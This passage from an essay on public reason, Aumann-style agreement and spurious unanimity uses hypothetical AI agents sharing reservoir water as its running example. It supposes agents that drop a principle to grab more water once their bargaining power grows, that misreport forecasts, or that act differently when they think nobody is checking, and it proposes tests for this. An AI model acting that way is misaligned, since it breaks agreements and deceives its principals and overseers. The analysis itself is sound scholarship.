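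Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of the consensus view, bases it on justice. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Public Reason*, sets out the argument that citizens need a common point of view from which to check whether their institutions are fair. Institutions that rested on one contested religion or philosophy would not be fair to everyone else. Quong has also argued that convergence invites insincerity, because an atheist who thinks a religious argument for a law is unsound can't honestly offer it to a believer as a justification.

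Gaus and Kevin Vallier defended the convergence view, which doesn't ask believers to set aside the reasons they care about most. Vallier accepts a reason only if other people can see it as a good one by its holder's own standards. On the convergence view, the three parties' separate reasons are enough to justify the flow limit at the reservoir. A consensus theorist would look for a reason that all three could cite to each other, such as that no user should ruin the river for the rest.

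Convergence makes some rules easier to justify and others harder, because a private reason can count against a rule as well as for it. If the trust's members believed that damming any river is wrong, that belief could block a sensible rule for operating the dam, even though the city and the cooperative had no reason to share it.

Whether an agreement passes the power test depends more on whether the parties' reasons depend on power than on whether they share those reasons. The cooperative and the trust had different religious and philosophical reasons for the equal split, and both sets of reasons still held after the court ruling. Two agents that each accept a deal because they can't get a better one have the same reason, but their agreement ends as soon as one of them can get a better one.

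### How each party knows that the others will comply

Even principled parties can fail to cooperate if they don't trust each other. Hédoin (2023), in *In Search of a Stable Consensus*, illustrates the problem with a simple game. Applied to the water agreement, it looks like this, with the cooperative's payoff first:

| | Trust keeps to the rule | Trust breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative keeps to the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
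| Cooperative breaks it | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both parties most want everyone to keep to the rule, but each does worst if it alone keeps to it. As Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich write in *When Public Reason Fails Us* (2016), "Those with a sense of justice aren't suckers." Let *p* be the probability that the trust keeps to the rule. The cooperative can expect 3*p* from keeping to it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from breaking it, so it should keep to the rule only if *p* is more than one half. The trust faces the same choice, so each has to guess what the other expects, and both may break the rule even though both would rather cooperate.

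Rawls hoped that citizens would reassure each other by defending their political positions with shared, public reasons. One problem is that people can easily give such reasons insincerely. The cooperative is better off if the trust keeps to the rule, so it has a motive to sound principled whatever it intends to do. Thrasher and Vallier add that when people mix public reasons with sectarian ones, listeners can't easily tell who is still committed to the agreement. An accidental breach may then look deliberate and provoke others. In experiments, talking beforehand tends to increase cooperation, but less so as the number of interactions grows.

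Hédoin describes a proof by Hun Chung that even when the share of unreasonable people is tiny, some version of the game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone breaks the rule. Reasonable people need to know that the others are reasonable, that the others know this about them, and so on without end.

Hédoin's partial solution relies on the habits of inference that members of a community share. When an official gives a familiar kind of public reason, each member concludes that the rest will comply, and expects the rest to conclude the same. Three copies of one language model might be a community in this limited sense, since they would tend to draw the same conclusions from the same message. But Hédoin admits that this doesn't solve the problem of noise and may not work in a very diverse society.

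Kogelmann and Stich defend convergence on this point. They argue that people can show their commitment by making the case for a rule in other groups' moral terms, because learning to do so takes effort. Language model agents can't show commitment this way, because they can argue fluently in the terms of almost any tradition with hardly any effort.

Thrasher and Vallier look for assurance in public signals outside the conversation, such as traffic lights, which coordinate people who have different reasons for following them. At the reservoir, the river authority could publish a release schedule that each agent has reason to follow as long as the others do. The parties could also pay deposits that they lose if they break the flow limit. The deposits would reassure everyone, but they would work equally well among agents with no principles, and they would stop working once the gain from breaking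 the limit exceeded the deposit.

### Who is left out of a consensus

In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus reflects who is currently dominant and excludes someone. Rawls seeks agreement among "reasonable" views, but Mouffe thinks that deciding which views are reasonable is a political choice that he presents as a moral one. People whose views are excluded then find that their opponents no longer see a need to answer them, and Mouffe fears that this pushes them towards extremists. She prefers open conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their side.

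Liberals reply that Rawls stops some doctrines from setting the terms of the constitution but lets the people who hold them keep their votes and their freedom of speech. Every political order has to refuse some demands, including Mouffe's own version, which requires adversaries to accept liberty and equality. A public principle also gives the losing side something to appeal to, as American civil rights campaigners appealed to equality under the law.

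This is a good answer to the charge that liberalism is unusual in excluding people, but it doesn't show that liberalism draws the line in the right place. Suppose a fishing village downstream also depends on the river but has no agent in the talks. The cooperative and the trust could unanimously agree, on principle, to divide the water equally between themselves and leave the village with none. Their principle of equal shares for everyone who depends on the river would entitle the village to a third of the water, but the village can't make that argument unless someone lets it into the talks.

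### How AI researchers use these ideas

Gabriel starts from the same problem as Rawls, which is that people disagree about morality. Designers who built one moral theory into a powerful AI system would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements, and considers three ways to find them. The first is an overlapping consensus, with human rights as the main candidate. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method.

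There is some evidence that the veil of ignorance leads to more stable choices. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. People who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off members first. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when they had a selfish reason to change it. This is close to Rawls's test, although the participants were humans and the stakes were small.

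Tan and colleagues propose that each of many AI systems should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. For agents that negotiate over water, the norms might forbid reporting false gauge readings and require an agent to honour a flow limit until the principals change it. Tan and colleagues reject the goal of aligning a single powerful AI system with the combined preferences of humanity. People want AI for many different purposes, and adding up their preferences gives them a reason to misreport them. It also mixes up what someone wants overall with what they think a particular rule should be.

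They call such approaches contractualist. Contractualists usually look for principles that people could justify to one another, while contractarians treat principles as the outcome of a rational bargain. The difference matters here because people negotiating norms also have something to fall back on if they don't agree. If the city can run its own agent without anyone's permission and the fishing village can't afford one, the city may get norms that suit it. Even if the agents then followed those norms faithfully, the norms would still be a modus vivendi between the people who wrote them.

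### Whether an AI agent can hold a principle

Rawls's account depends on human psychology. He assumes that people can acquire a sense of justice, that they will do their part in fair arrangements if they have reasonable assurance that others will too, and that trust grows as cooperation succeeds. Whether a language model has moral motives in this sense is an open question. But knowing how the agent behaves may be enough to predict whether an agreement will last. An agent holds a principle in a weaker, behavioral sense if it reliably acts on the considerations the principle picks out, even when this sets back its other goals, and continues to do so when its bargaining power grows.

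An agent that only maximises its principal's water supply doesn't qualify as agreeing from principle. Rawls similarly worried that utilitarians might have to restrict some people's liberties if that produced the most welfare overall. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a reward, resembles utilitarianism and may make it hard to guarantee that the agent respects rights. Tan and colleagues respond that a capable agent does not have to be a maximiser of this kind. In 2020 Gabriel also thought that most existing AI agents could not follow contractualist theories, because they would have to understand what a reason is. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, but it is still uncertain whether the reasons they give control what they do.

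Researchers could test this with the water example by giving an agent the principle of equal shares, letting it agree to 5 and 5, and then raising its fallback from 2 to 6. If it then asks for 7, it is probably bargaining. If it keeps to 5, it may be following the principle, but it may also be splitting things equally out of habit or have failed to notice that its position improved. To rule out these other explanations, the researchers could use a principle that requires an unequal split, such as division according to need, and check separately that the agent can work out the Nash solution. They could also change a fact that matters to the principle, such as how much water the fish need. A principled agent should respond to that change and ignore the increase in its own power.

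The researchers would then have to arrange for the agent to lose more by following the principle, start new conversations, and let the agent believe that nobody was checking. They should also have its principal tell it to take all it can get. The studies by Maiya and Wu suggest that a principle would hold up better if it came from training rather than a prompt, but neither study varied bargaining power.

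Passing all these tests would not make the agreement safe, because the cooperative could replace its agent with one that asks for 7 units. Unlike Rawls's citizens, who act on their own principles, an AI agent acts for someone else. The equal split would survive the court ruling only if the cooperative's members also accepted the principle or had given up the power to change their agent's instructions.

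## Whether discussion would bring the reasons together

The cooperative and the trust supported the equal split for different reasons, one religious and the other about common property. If enough discussion would lead them to the same reasons, their shallow agreement would only be a step toward a deeper one, and they might do better to keep talking than to settle for it. Reasons combine beliefs and values, and discussion is much more likely to bring the parties together on beliefs than on values.

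### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under certain conditions two people cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose the city's agent and the cooperative's agent each estimate the probability of a wet April. They have a common prior, so they would give the same estimates if they had the same evidence. Each updates this prior correctly on the evidence it has. Their current estimates are also common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these assumptions the two estimates must be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

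The proof starts with the set *K* of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the agents. The city's agent might have seen different things in different situations in *K*, but its estimate is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, *p*, in all of them. The average of its estimates across *K* is then also *p*, and that average is the probability of a wet April given *K*. By the same argument, the cooperative's estimate, *q*, equals the probability of a wet April given *K*. The agents have a common prior, so they assign the same probability to a wet April given *K*, and *p* = *q*.

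Estimates usually become common knowledge only through discussion. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two agents can make their estimates common knowledge by taking turns announcing them, each updating on the other's latest announcement. If the number of possible situations is finite, the estimates become equal after a finite number of turns.

Suppose the river has nine equally likely levels, and the fish eggs survive only at levels 3 and 4. The city's gauge shows only whether the level is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and the cooperative's shows only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each agent knows how the other's gauge works. The actual level is 2, and the agents take turns estimating the chance that the eggs will survive.

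| Speaker | Estimate | What the other agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1/3 | The level is not 7–9, or the city's agent would have said 0 |
| Cooperative | 1/2 | The level is 1–4, or the cooperative's agent would have said 0 |
| City | 1/3 | The level is not 4, or the city's agent would now have said 1 |
| Cooperative | 1/3 | Nothing new |

The city's agent gives the same estimate twice, and the cooperative's agent lowers its own estimate from 1/2 to 1/3 after hearing it the second time. Each agent has to work out exactly what the other would have said if it had seen something else in order to follow the conversation.

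### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

In the river example, the agents end up with the estimate they would have reached by showing each other their gauges, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin after it is tossed, and someone asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Each agent says one half, whatever it sees. Their estimates agree at once, and they could repeat them forever without learning anything. If each had said "heads" or "tails" instead, both would have known whether the coins matched.

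The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Suppose engineers have repaired one of the dam's two gates, and only the city's agent knows which. Only the cooperative's agent knows which gate the April release will use. If each thinks the two gates equally likely, both put the chance of a safe release at one half and vote to hold the water back. They share a belief and a reason for their vote, but neither knows whether the release will use the repaired gate, which is the fact that should decide it.

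Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis pointed out that agreed estimates can differ from pooled ones in this way, but they also showed that for almost every prior, exact estimates reveal the evidence and so prevent the difference. If both coins land heads 60% of the time, an agent that sees heads says 0.6 and an agent that sees tails says 0.4, so each estimate reveals what the agent saw. Rounding can hide the evidence again. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, the estimates are 0.51 and 0.49, and both round to 0.5. A vote for or against a release is a much cruder kind of rounding, so a unanimous vote may leave most of the evidence unshared.

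*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which agents that agree are also accurate, meaning that their estimates are close to what they would be if the agents pooled all their information. Roughly, each agent's evidence must be less informative to someone who already has the other's. Two rain gauges in the same valley would normally meet this condition. The two coins don't, because each is useless alone but the two together are decisive. Under the same condition, agents that come close to agreement also stay fairly close as they keep talking. Without it, they may nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply. Such an agreement could fail the test of new information even if nothing outside the conversation had changed, because one agent might mention something it had known all along.

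### How much talk it takes

Eventual agreement is useful only if it doesn't take too long. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that it doesn't for two agents with a common prior. They need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, where ε (epsilon) is the largest gap between their estimates that still counts as agreement and δ (delta) is the acceptable probability of failing to get that close. Getting within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability takes on the order of 1,000 messages, and halving the gap multiplies the number by four. Each message can be as short as two bits. The number doesn't depend on how much the agents know, so two agents with libraries of weather data need no more messages than two agents with a page each.

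Language model agents can exchange that many messages in a day, so computation is more likely to limit them. Ideal agents would have to track every situation that each new message rules out. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate this, but the computation required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is not practical.

Fast agreement also proves little by itself. Two agents that ignored all their evidence and always said one half would agree before exchanging any messages. Ordinary conversations also don't look much like Aaronson's. In his, if the cooperative's agent puts the chance of a wet April at 5% and the city's agent answers 90%, the city's agent should expect the cooperative's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas hardly anyone expects to move a colleague that far with one number.

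Aaronson concludes that if honest, rational agents still disagree, it is most likely because their priors differ. Two agents that run on copies of the same model may well have close to a common prior. There is less reason to expect this of agents from different companies, and nobody can inspect a language model's prior to check.

Agents with different values may also fail to meet the other assumption, honesty. In a separate 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an informed adviser can credibly pass on less information the more its interests differ from the listener's, and none once they differ enough. At the reservoir, the trust wants water held back, and a forecast of drought would persuade the others to do that, so they have reason to discount any drought the trust's agent predicts. Different values can therefore also keep agents from agreeing in their beliefs, unless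 they can check each other's evidence.

### Agreement on many objectives

Most of Aaronson's analysis concerns agents that share a prior and estimate a single quantity. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first appeared in 2025) drops both restrictions. It considers *N* agents, human or AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective is a score from 0 to 1, such as how well the eggs survive, that depends on which of *D* possible states the world is in. The agents agree when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of the score are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

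Nayebi proves that in the worst case, whatever method the agents use to communicate, the number of bits they must exchange is at least on the order of

*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

Going from one objective to 100 multiplies this minimum by 100. Going from 3 agents to 30 multiplies it by another 100, because every pair has to agree. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Faster computers don't lower it, since it applies even to agents with unlimited computing power.

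A hundred objectives would still be manageable, but there would be too many if people's values were so sensitive to circumstances that each state of the world needed its own. A situation with 50 yes-or-no features has about a million billion possible states. Nayebi concludes that agreement on "all human values" is intractable and that people must choose a short list of objectives instead.

The theorem supports the advice to keep the list short, but its bound holds only for some sets of objectives and priors, so the claim about all human values needs a further premise. Human values overlap a great deal, and two agents that agree that cruelty is bad will agree about a huge number of cases. Whether our values amount to billions of separate objectives or a few dozen depends on facts about people that the theorem doesn't establish.

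Nayebi also gives methods that guarantee the agents will eventually agree, but the guarantee is very weak for agents with limited computing power. Two such agents with a common prior and one objective, who count as agreeing if they are within 0.5 of each other at least half the time, are guaranteed to agree only within about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps. For comparison, the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. This limit on the number of steps is an upper bound for one method, so agents may agree much sooner in practice.

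For the reservoir, it matters more that all of Nayebi's agents use the same scores. They disagree about how well a release would protect the fish or the wheat, and the theorem gives the amount of discussion needed to settle that. They could agree to within 1% on both scores and still vote differently, because the model doesn't require them all to weigh the two scores in the same way.

Nayebi notes that agents don't always need to agree on full estimates, and that the framework also covers agreement on which action is best. This is a good reason to settle on actions, because one question can replace a long list of objectives. But this reasoning depends on the agents measuring "best" by the same standard, and the city, the cooperative and the trust don't.

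Even agents with a shared standard can settle on an action too early. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that share the same payoff and tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. This process guarantees a share of the best possible payoff that falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication. If a good decision depends on combining many pieces of evidence, agents that discuss only their favourite actions may agree on a poor one.

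### Whether values would converge as well

Aumann's theorem is about the probability of events such as a wet April. It could apply to the claim that fish matter more than wheat only if that claim is true or false and the agents could have evidence about it. If the claim instead expresses what the trust cares about, the agents have no common fact to estimate, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree.

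Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…* that much work on AI alignment assumes that values would converge. This assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational agents would eventually share one ethics given enough time, information and reasoning ability, and freedom from bias and coercion. A well-known example of such work is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together.

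Leibo and colleagues think the axiom is optional, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom and get a different but consistent geometry, such as that of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suggest that researchers could likewise build a theory of AI safety that treats moral disagreement as permanent.

They also doubt the axiom, because many disagreements persist among people with plenty of education, information and time. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think shares should depend on need, effort or rank. Communities also differ in what they accept as a good argument. Some want a repeatable experiment and others defer to scripture or their elders, so two communities may have no common way to settle a dispute.

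This evidence can't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people under the ideal conditions it describes. But the agents at the reservoir have to vote this month, under ordinary conditions. They only need to know whether discussion brings values together under those conditions, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't.

Leibo and colleagues go further and don't assume that views would converge even on factual questions, since standards of evidence are cultural norms too. That seems too strong for a dispute about a river gauge. They still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those between incompatible values, and defending shallow agreements requires only this weaker distinction.

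### Norms of appropriateness

Instead of convergence, Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should behave appropriately, which means following the conventions, norms and institutions of their setting. Members of a legislature can disagree about almost everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same rules of procedure. A society can function even when many people only act as if they agree with its rules.

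They offer four design principles. An AI system should know about its setting, so the trust's agent would need to know that it is spawning season and that the river authority has declared a drought. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use. The systems should keep adjusting to approval and disapproval after release. And several overlapping authorities should share control, so the river authority might limit the flow, a court might protect the village downstream, and each principal would instruct its own agent within those limits.

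This aim is more modest than Rawls's. Leibo and colleagues accept that people may comply because they think a procedure is legitimate, because the state forces them to, because they benefit, or out of habit. Rawls would class agreements that rest on force or self-interest as a modus vivendi. Leibo and colleagues' answer is to spread power so that no party can overturn the procedures alone, but this protects an agreement only as long as power stays spread out.

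Readers of the version they posted on an online forum raised a different objection. One wrote that hardly anyone in AI alignment holds the axiom, since an agent of any intelligence could have any values, and that Yudkowsky's proposal would act only where people's values already cohere. Leibo and colleagues replied that social norms help to produce values, so values are not fixed in advance. People can't easily tell from inside a culture which of their values outsiders share, so what one group sees as common ground may seem imposed to another.

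They don't dwell on this consequence of their reply, but if norms shape values, then parties who cooperate under the same norms for long enough may come to value the same things, as Rawls hoped, even if argument never persuades them. Experiments have begun to examine whether language models' values converge during discussion.

Another reader said that some practices are atrocities, and that people should oppose them rather than find a way to coexist. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist, since the mechanisms that let people live together can work well or badly. They also accept that pluralist societies rely on widely shared condemnation of acts such as war crimes. But they defend that condemnation as a useful human invention, which won't satisfy someone who thinks the acts would be wrong even if nobody condemned them.

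### Dai's doubts about lasting pluralism

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, expects AI agents to end up with the same values. Agents that share values can work together without bargaining over the results or checking that nobody cheats, so they should outcompete groups that have to do both. In that case, agreement on actions without agreement on reasons would matter only until the agents' values converged.

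This convergence would come from competition, which doesn't ensure that the winning values are good. It would also require the trust to accept an agent that no longer puts fish first. Leibo and colleagues think the main danger from advanced AI is that one party or tightly knit coalition gains overwhelming power, and a population of agents with identical values comes close to being such a coalition. If Dai's forecast is right, Leibo and colleagues have a stronger reason to build institutions that keep control divided, though it is far from clear that those institutions could withstand the competition.

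Dai also thinks that settling questions of value may take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved, and that the breakthrough would have to convince everyone. Until then, nobody knows whether more discussion leads towards the truth. Dai suspects that morality is partly a status game, in which people take positions that raise their standing. If so, a group can converge on a value because its members reward each other for stating it, and the norms of appropriateness that Leibo and colleagues rely on may have arisen the same way.

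AI could make this worse if, as Dai fears, AI systems become better at producing plausible arguments than at making real progress in fields like philosophy, where mistakes are hard to detect. If the trust's agent became convinced after a long debate that wheat matters more than fish, the trust's members couldn't easily tell whether it had learned something or had lost to a more persuasive opponent. They would have reason to prefer an agent that can compromise on the action without giving up its values.

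Others think that AI systems have already converged on what goodness really is. In the online exchange *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad proposes that leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good sometime between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On this view, goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits the world. But leading models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent minds. Zhang and colleagues also found that models diverged widely when two values conflicted, although the researchers chose their cases to provoke divergence. Even if the agents shared a concept of goodness, their principals' interests could still differ.

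### Which disagreements are worth discussing

The agents at the reservoir can find out what kind of disagreement they have by asking how each would vote if it accepted the others' forecast. If their votes would then match, the dispute is about the weather, and Aumann's and Aaronson's results give them good reason to keep talking. The coin example also gives them reason to exchange gauge readings as well as conclusions. If their votes would still differ, more talk about the weather won't help. They could go on to argue about the value of fish, but these results give no reason to expect agreement before the river rises, so they do better to look for a release they can all accept.

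Readings can reveal private information just as explanations can, so the river authority could collect everyone's readings in confidence and publish only a joint forecast. The agents would then vote knowing nearly everything that any of them knew, and their agreement would be less likely to break down because one of them had withheld something.

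## Unanimity that rests on opposite reasons

Suppose the cooperative's agent and the trust's agent have compared forecasts for the summer and neither has revised its own. They may still agree on what to do. Sometimes they agree only because their forecasts differ, and then a discussion that made the forecasts converge would end the agreement.

### A plan that both parties expect to gain from

The two agents are considering a plan to hold water back and commit all of it in advance, to the crops if the summer is dry and to the river if it is wet. The cooperative values water for the crops at 10 and water for the river at 0, and the trust does the reverse. If they don't hold the water, each party gets an outcome it values at 6.

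| | Probability of a dry summer | Value if dry | Value if wet | Expected value of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative's agent | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Trust's agent | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Both agents expect 8 from holding the water, which is more than 6, so both sign.

An arbitrator who averaged their forecasts and their values would reject the plan. On the averages, a dry summer has a probability of 0.5 and each outcome of holding the water is worth 5, so holding it is worth 5, while not holding it is worth 6. The arbitrator could reach this conclusion without a forecast, because whatever the weather, the two parties together get 10 from holding the water and 12 from not holding it. (Adding their values together assumes that a unit means the same to both.) Both parties sign because each expects to get the 10.

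A shared forecast would also end the agreement. If both agents gave a dry summer the same probability *p*, the cooperative's agent would expect 10*p* from holding and would sign only if *p* was above 0.6, while the trust's agent would expect 10(1 − *p*) and would sign only if *p* was below 0.4. No value of *p* would lead both to sign, and neither would sign if *p* was between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Mongin's argument

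Most economists would approve of the plan at first sight because of the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, anyone judging on the group's behalf should prefer it too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that the principle fails when people's reasons conflict.

The argument has three premises about an observer, such as the arbitrator, who wants to judge which option is better for the group. First, the observer needs reasons for the judgement. Second, people's preferences are not reasons by themselves, since some only express a taste and others are bad for the people who have them, like a smoker's preference to keep smoking. Third, the observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, because the Pareto principle is meant to respect individuals and not the observer's own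 values.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the individuals' reasons. If those conflict, the observer would need a further principle to choose between them, which the last premise rules out. So the observer may agree with the unanimous preference but doesn't have to.

Mongin illustrates this with a poor country, L, across a river from a fast-growing neighbour, T. An international organisation will pay for a bridge once the people of L agree. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in a flood of products, people and techniques from T, and hopes they will sweep away a backward way of life. The other group expects T's businesses to ignore such a small country, so it thinks the bridge will make life a little easier for the poor and leave their traditions intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin concludes that the organisation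 should not treat their unanimity as a reason to build it.

Mongin defines spurious unanimity broadly, as a shared preference without shared reasons. This definition would include the original March vote at the reservoir, when the agents had different reasons that could all be true. But the argument depends on conflicting reasons, so it is much stronger against the summer plan, where nobody can accept both forecasts.

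### How easily such cases arise

Mongin also gives a general way to construct cases of spurious unanimity, using expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and a utility, or value, to each consequence. The agent ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each consequence's utility multiplied by its probability.

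Take two consequences, *c* and *d*, which two agents rank in opposite orders. Then take an event *E* that the agent who prefers *c* thinks more likely than not, and that the other agent thinks less likely than not. Action *a* leads to *c* if *E* happens and to *d* if it doesn't. Action *b* does the reverse. For either agent, the expected utility of *a* minus the expected utility of *b* is

[P(*E*) − P(not *E*)] × [U(*c*) − U(*d*)]

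Both brackets are positive for the agent who prefers *c* and negative for the other agent, so their product is positive for each, and both agents prefer *a*. In the reservoir example, *c* is water for the crops and *E* is a dry summer. Action *b* would send the water to the river in a dry summer and to the crops in a wet one. Each agent expects 2 from *b*, compared with 8 from the original plan.

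Spurious unanimity can arise even when both forecasts are on the same side of one half. Suppose the agents gave a dry summer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both thought that a spinner had a 70% chance of stopping on red, whatever the weather. They would then give "dry and red" probabilities of 0.56 and 0.42, which are on opposite sides of one half, so both could favor a plan that depended on that combination, for opposite reasons. Mongin shows that with enough events to choose from, any difference in beliefs leads to infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity if the agents also rank some consequences in opposite orders.

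Agents can also agree on a procedure for opposite reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes two groups who disagree about an amendment. Each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, so both support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. AI agents that couldn't agree on a release might likewise agree to put it to a vote because some of them had overestimated how many others were on their side.

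### Why a group cannot respect every unanimous preference

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied groups whose members all agree on the probabilities. He proved that if such a group maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. This gave economists a simple way to combine people's values. *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020) describes how Mongin showed in 1995 that when members have different beliefs, a group can't both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference unless one member is a dictator.

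The reservoir example shows why. To respect every preference that the two agents share, the group has to rank plans by a weighted sum of what each agent expects on its own forecast. With equal weights, a gain for the cooperative in a dry summer counts in proportion to 0.8, and an equal gain for the trust counts in proportion to 0.2. In a wet summer these numbers swap. So the group has to count the cooperative's gains four times as much as the trust's if the summer is dry, and the trust's gains four times as much as the cooperative's if it is wet.

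No single agent with one forecast and one fixed set of values behaves like that. The weather can change what such an agent gets, but not how much it cares about crops compared with fish. The conflict disappears if the two forecasts are the same, or if one party dictates the group's choices. Dictatorship still violates a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which requires the group to side with a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent. An indifferent dictator could ignore that member.

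According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle, because they think a group's preferences should be as consistent as a rational individual's. The argument from spurious unanimity leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. It also suggests that a narrower form of the principle could be kept.

### Which unanimous preferences to respect

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five-sixths. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs they wouldn't fight. The economists therefore apply the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that the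 group's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its forecast a weighted average of theirs, although ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. The arbitrator at the reservoir followed this method with equal weights.

Another approach is to respect unanimity when people agree about values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a principle of this kind from the economist Eric Danan and colleagues. Suppose the city's agent and the cooperative's agent both want a full reservoir in July and value the possible outcomes in the same way. One puts the probability of a dry summer at 0.6 and the other at 0.8, and both prefer to hold the water. Expected value changes linearly with probability, so if holding is better at 0.6 and at 0.8, it is also better at every probability in between, and the agents can hold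 the water without settling their disagreement about the weather.

Both approaches can go wrong when the parties have private evidence. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even. Each has drawn a white ball and assumes that the other drew a black one, so both answer "odd". The observer can infer from their answers that both balls were white, so the total is two and both are wrong.

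*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the rule about shared probabilities. The rule can commit a group to a choice that every member would reject if they pooled their information. Anyone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the rule knows enough to pool the information first.

The rule about shared probabilities is also too strict in some cases, because it gives no support to sensible deals between people who disagree. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist, Agnes, who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk $1 million of her own money. An investor, Barry, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he agrees to provide the money in return for half of the $10 million profit the company would make if it succeeded. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or $0.8 million.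 The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since it would still suit both of them if they shared Agnes's forecast.

A deal passes the no-betting test if everyone prefers it to the alternative and there is at least one shared forecast under which they would all still prefer it. The start-up passes, but the plan for the summer fails because there is no value of *p* at which both parties would still sign.

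This test treats differences in belief more strictly than differences in taste. Suppose Alice gives Bob a banana for an apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. She thinks the probability is two-thirds, and he thinks it is one-third. The two exchanges can have the same mathematics, but Alice and Bob can both be right about which fruit they like, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about the oil price.

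Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want to destroy the traditions and would rather the poor stayed as they are, since comfortable people make political demands. Sentimentalists want to help the poor and would rather keep the traditions. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks an observer still has no reason to endorse it.

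That is harder to accept, because both groups will get what they expect and neither will regret its vote. Compared with the plan for the summer, their agreement is less vulnerable to new information about the bridge but more vulnerable to a new option. If someone proposed a ferry that would help the poor without destroying the traditions, the sentimentalists would switch to it and the cynics would oppose it.

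### When forecasts are imprecise

An agent that cannot give a single probability for a dry summer might say only that it is between 0.5 and 0.9. In one common model, the agent then ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in that range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such agents can obey the Pareto principle without ignoring anyone, provided that their ranges all share at least one probability. This agent and a second with a range from 0.1 to 0.5 would meet the condition, because both ranges include 0.5.

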